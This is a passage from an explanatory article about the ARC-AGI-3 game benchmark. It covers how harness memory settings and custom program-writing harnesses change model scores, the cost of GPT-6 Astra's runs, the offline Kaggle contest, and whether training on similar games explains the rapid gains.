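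The third error was to learn the wrong lesson from a success. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them. The run still scored 2.04%.

The two models also differed. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to come up with the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, it identified the mirrored movements, then went back to considering whether the game was *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* or the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because OpenAI's service did not return the model's private reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode that prompted it to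 describe its thinking.

ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. But the model may have wavered partly because the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move.

### What the harness discarded between moves

OpenAI identified this problem in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. A reasoning model first thinks privately, often at length, and then gives a short reply. With the official harness, each move worked like this:

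1. The harness sent the model the current screen as a grid of text, along with a record of earlier screens, moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned about the game and replied with a move, sometimes adding a brief note.
3. The harness kept the reply and discarded the reasoning.
4. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

Suppose the model worked out at move 10 that turning an object would open a door, and replied only with the key to press. At move 11 it could see that it had pressed the key but not why, so it had to work out the game again.

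The length limit made this worse. A full screen has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of vc33 takes around 50 moves, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, as the simple *Pokémon* harness did every 20 turns. On the 25 public games, these settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

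In the same analysis, OpenAI used the records of ARC Prize's testers to estimate that the average person scored 48% on the public games, which is a better human comparison than the official 100%. Sol was therefore still below the average tester, but much closer than its official score suggested.

### The case for each harness

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always tests a model together with its harness. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. A harness without these settings tests the model under conditions that few customers would choose. The human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

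ARC Prize wanted every model to face the same conditions. The Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, and the prompt includes a notice that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. A model that understands the game can therefore write down whatever it will need later. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to do this without task-specific help.

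It also had evidence that a harness can give a misleading impression of progress. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. The Duke University harness let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. In a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, the model scored 0% both times. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as clear evidence that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games.

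The Duke harness did carry over to at least one new game, since the researchers had not seen tr87 when they built it. The result also shows, as the paper notes, that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and play well under the right conditions. However, the harness did not work reliably across games.

In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

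This seems the right place to draw the line, because remembering one's own reasoning is useful in any long task and gives the model no information about the games. But remembering its reasoning did not put Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is for the public games, though, while Opus 5's 30.2% is for the harder semi-private ones. If Sol's semi-private score had risen in the same proportion as its public one, it would have reached only about 22%.

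### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other developers changed much more than two settings. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model first decide which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program and checks the program's predictions against what has already happened. If they match, it plans its moves inside the program, where mistakes don't affect the actual game. If a move has an unexpected result, it revises the program.

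Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, so the program-writing method raised its score much further without changing the model's weights.

The figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. When a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, whereas each human tester had only one attempt.

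In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The gain from the harness alone is probably smaller than that, because the 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches Opus 5's verified score on the semi-private ones. Strands Agents, a maker of software for building agents, reported 99.95% on the 25 public games with a harness that keeps the history in a searchable log, and its agent wrote 734 scripts in the process.

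These scores cannot show how well the harnesses would perform on unfamiliar games, because their developers could study the public ones. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) illustrates how much knowledge of the games can help. An agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100% and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, then scored 96.42% using those manuals. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has a verified score of 35% on the semi-private games, for which it had no manual.

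### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and cost for six reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
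|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter but changed it greatly with the Standard harness, where low effort scored worst, even below no reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain this. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

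More reasoning also tended to make the test cheaper, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. Across all settings and both the public and semi-private games, runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.7 times as fast, and they used 49% less text when both harnesses led to a solution.

The best result cost about $18,800, or $342 per game. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $12.78 per game, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. At their 42% success rate on the public games, paying testers until one of them finishes a game would cost around $35, so Astra was about ten times as expensive. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. This is a poor comparison with the price of an AI service, which covers much more than energy.

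After these tests, ARC Prize decided to report both results for future models, labeled separately. The Standard score compares models using the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the Standard harness, but Astra leads with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize expects a future general AI to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and that stricter test is still some way from solved.

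### How Astra played

Astra wrote unusually compact notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, part algebra and part computer code, to record where things were and what it planned to do next. In s5i5, which has mechanisms that grow and shrink, it listed three changes in order as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the mechanisms. Another note listed the coordinates of the buttons that performed each change. In wa30, a single line recorded the turn number, the character's position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing.

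Such notes address the first error ARC Prize found in the spring, in which models identified what an action did but could not use that information in a plan. The notes use the same system of symbols for the effect of each control and for the plan.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline covers only people who completed the level. However, Astra could reason before each move for as long as its settings allowed, while people had at most 30 minutes for the entire game.

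ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games. It now thinks the best models' results are nearly all-or-nothing, because once a model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person or fewer. If this holds, the disputed squaring of the efficiency ratio matters less than critics feared, at least for the best models, because they rarely use many extra moves on the levels they complete.

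The score can no longer separate models at the top. Each level's score is capped at 115%, so an agent that uses half as many moves as people earns 115% instead of 400%. An agent also doesn't need to beat people on every level to score 100%. In a game with six levels, it could use 26% more moves than the baseline on the last level if it earned the maximum on the first five.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, an elaborate harness in which the model can write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, not even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

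### The offline contest

Entrants in the ARC Prize competition could not use Astra or any other commercial service because the contest ran on the data-science site Kaggle, where entries must work offline and within strict computing limits. ARC Prize scores entries on the 55 fully private games.

Tufa Labs, a Zurich research group, built StochasticGoose, the winner of the 2025 preview. In a podcast interview with Tim Scarfe, the team recounts how this brute-force method collapsed once ARC Prize began to score efficiency. Its new system, The Duck, won the first interim prize in June 2026. As ARC Prize describes it, The Duck runs a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which treats each game as a programming problem:

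1. The harness turns the state of the game into Python variables.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture, as a grid of characters or through a tool that enlarges one region, whichever suits the situation.
3. It reasons, writes some code and runs it.
4. It makes a move, looks at the result and starts again.

The Duck keeps the conversation short by dropping the oldest messages, a practice OpenAI had objected to in the official harness. But it also keeps a Python session open, where the model can store what it has learned.

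Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model worse, and credited most of its progress to better models and using pictures. Similarly, the third-placed entry could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off. Its author also found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict the contest score, which supports ARC Prize's decision to ignore public scores on its official leaderboard.

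According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox, who had also worked on the Duke harness, and co-authors won a separate competition for papers. Their method lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

Tufa Labs' score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness, but the two are not comparable because the games were different and the Kaggle teams built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The result is still remarkable for a system that can run offline, since leading commercial models scored below 1% as recently as March.

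### Could practice on similar games explain the scores?

Purpose-built systems succeeded on hidden games, so the commercial models may also have had special preparation, such as training on generated imitations of the benchmark's games. ARC Prize thinks that training on imitation tasks weakened its earlier benchmarks. GPT-6 came out more than five months after ARC-AGI-3, which left enough time for such preparation.

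The speed of the improvement fits this explanation. OpenAI's score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. Among smaller models, skill at the older puzzles also helps little with the new games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. If training on one puzzle format carries over so poorly to another, a model that masters the new format may have practiced that format too.

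There are also good reasons to doubt it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema and no retraining, so it already had much of the necessary ability. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Sol heavily for these games, since that would probably have raised its official score above 7.8%. Opus 4.6, which ARC Prize tested at the launch, could already play at least one game almost perfectly with the Duke harness. The later models may therefore have needed better memory and more consistent reasoning rather than a new skill. Astra also improved at very different tasks, and won a game of NetHack in the same month.

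Neither side has direct evidence. In its account of Astra's runs, ARC Prize mentions no clue like the colour code that Gemini 3 Deep Think used unprompted. Astra could have learned to write its shorthand notes by practising on similar games or by solving programming problems, so they don't settle the question. Google and Anthropic also passed 97% within about ten weeks of OpenAI, which could reflect general progress or similar training at all three companies.

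The semi-private games could also have leaked, since ARC Prize had tested at least three OpenAI models on them before Astra. ARC Prize considers the risk small, and there is no sign that OpenAI trained on the games. Testing Astra on the fully private games would remove most of the doubt, as long as OpenAI could not keep them afterwards.

The result would still be meaningful even if the model had practiced heavily on similar games. The hidden games have mechanics that the public ones lack, so a model could not have completed them by replaying memorized moves. It would have had to learn how to investigate this kind of game, as DeepMind's AdA did in XLand. That ability is narrower than the ability to cope with anything unfamiliar. To find out which of these a model has, a tester would need new games in a format that no company could have prepared for.

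### What ARC Prize claims, and ARC-AGI-4

Astra's score of 100% is strong evidence that it can work out the rules and goal of an unseen game from very few moves. The games are unusually tidy, though, with no randomness or time pressure and a definite solution to every level. The model also receives each screen as exact text, so it never has to identify blurred or obscured objects in an image.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this in September. It called Astra's result a "step-function change" in what the best models can do, but noted that the benchmark has a narrow format and does not represent real-world complexity.

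In September the foundation was considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Faisal reports that it now plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to score, because a program can check whether a player has finished a level more easily than whether an idea is new and valuable.
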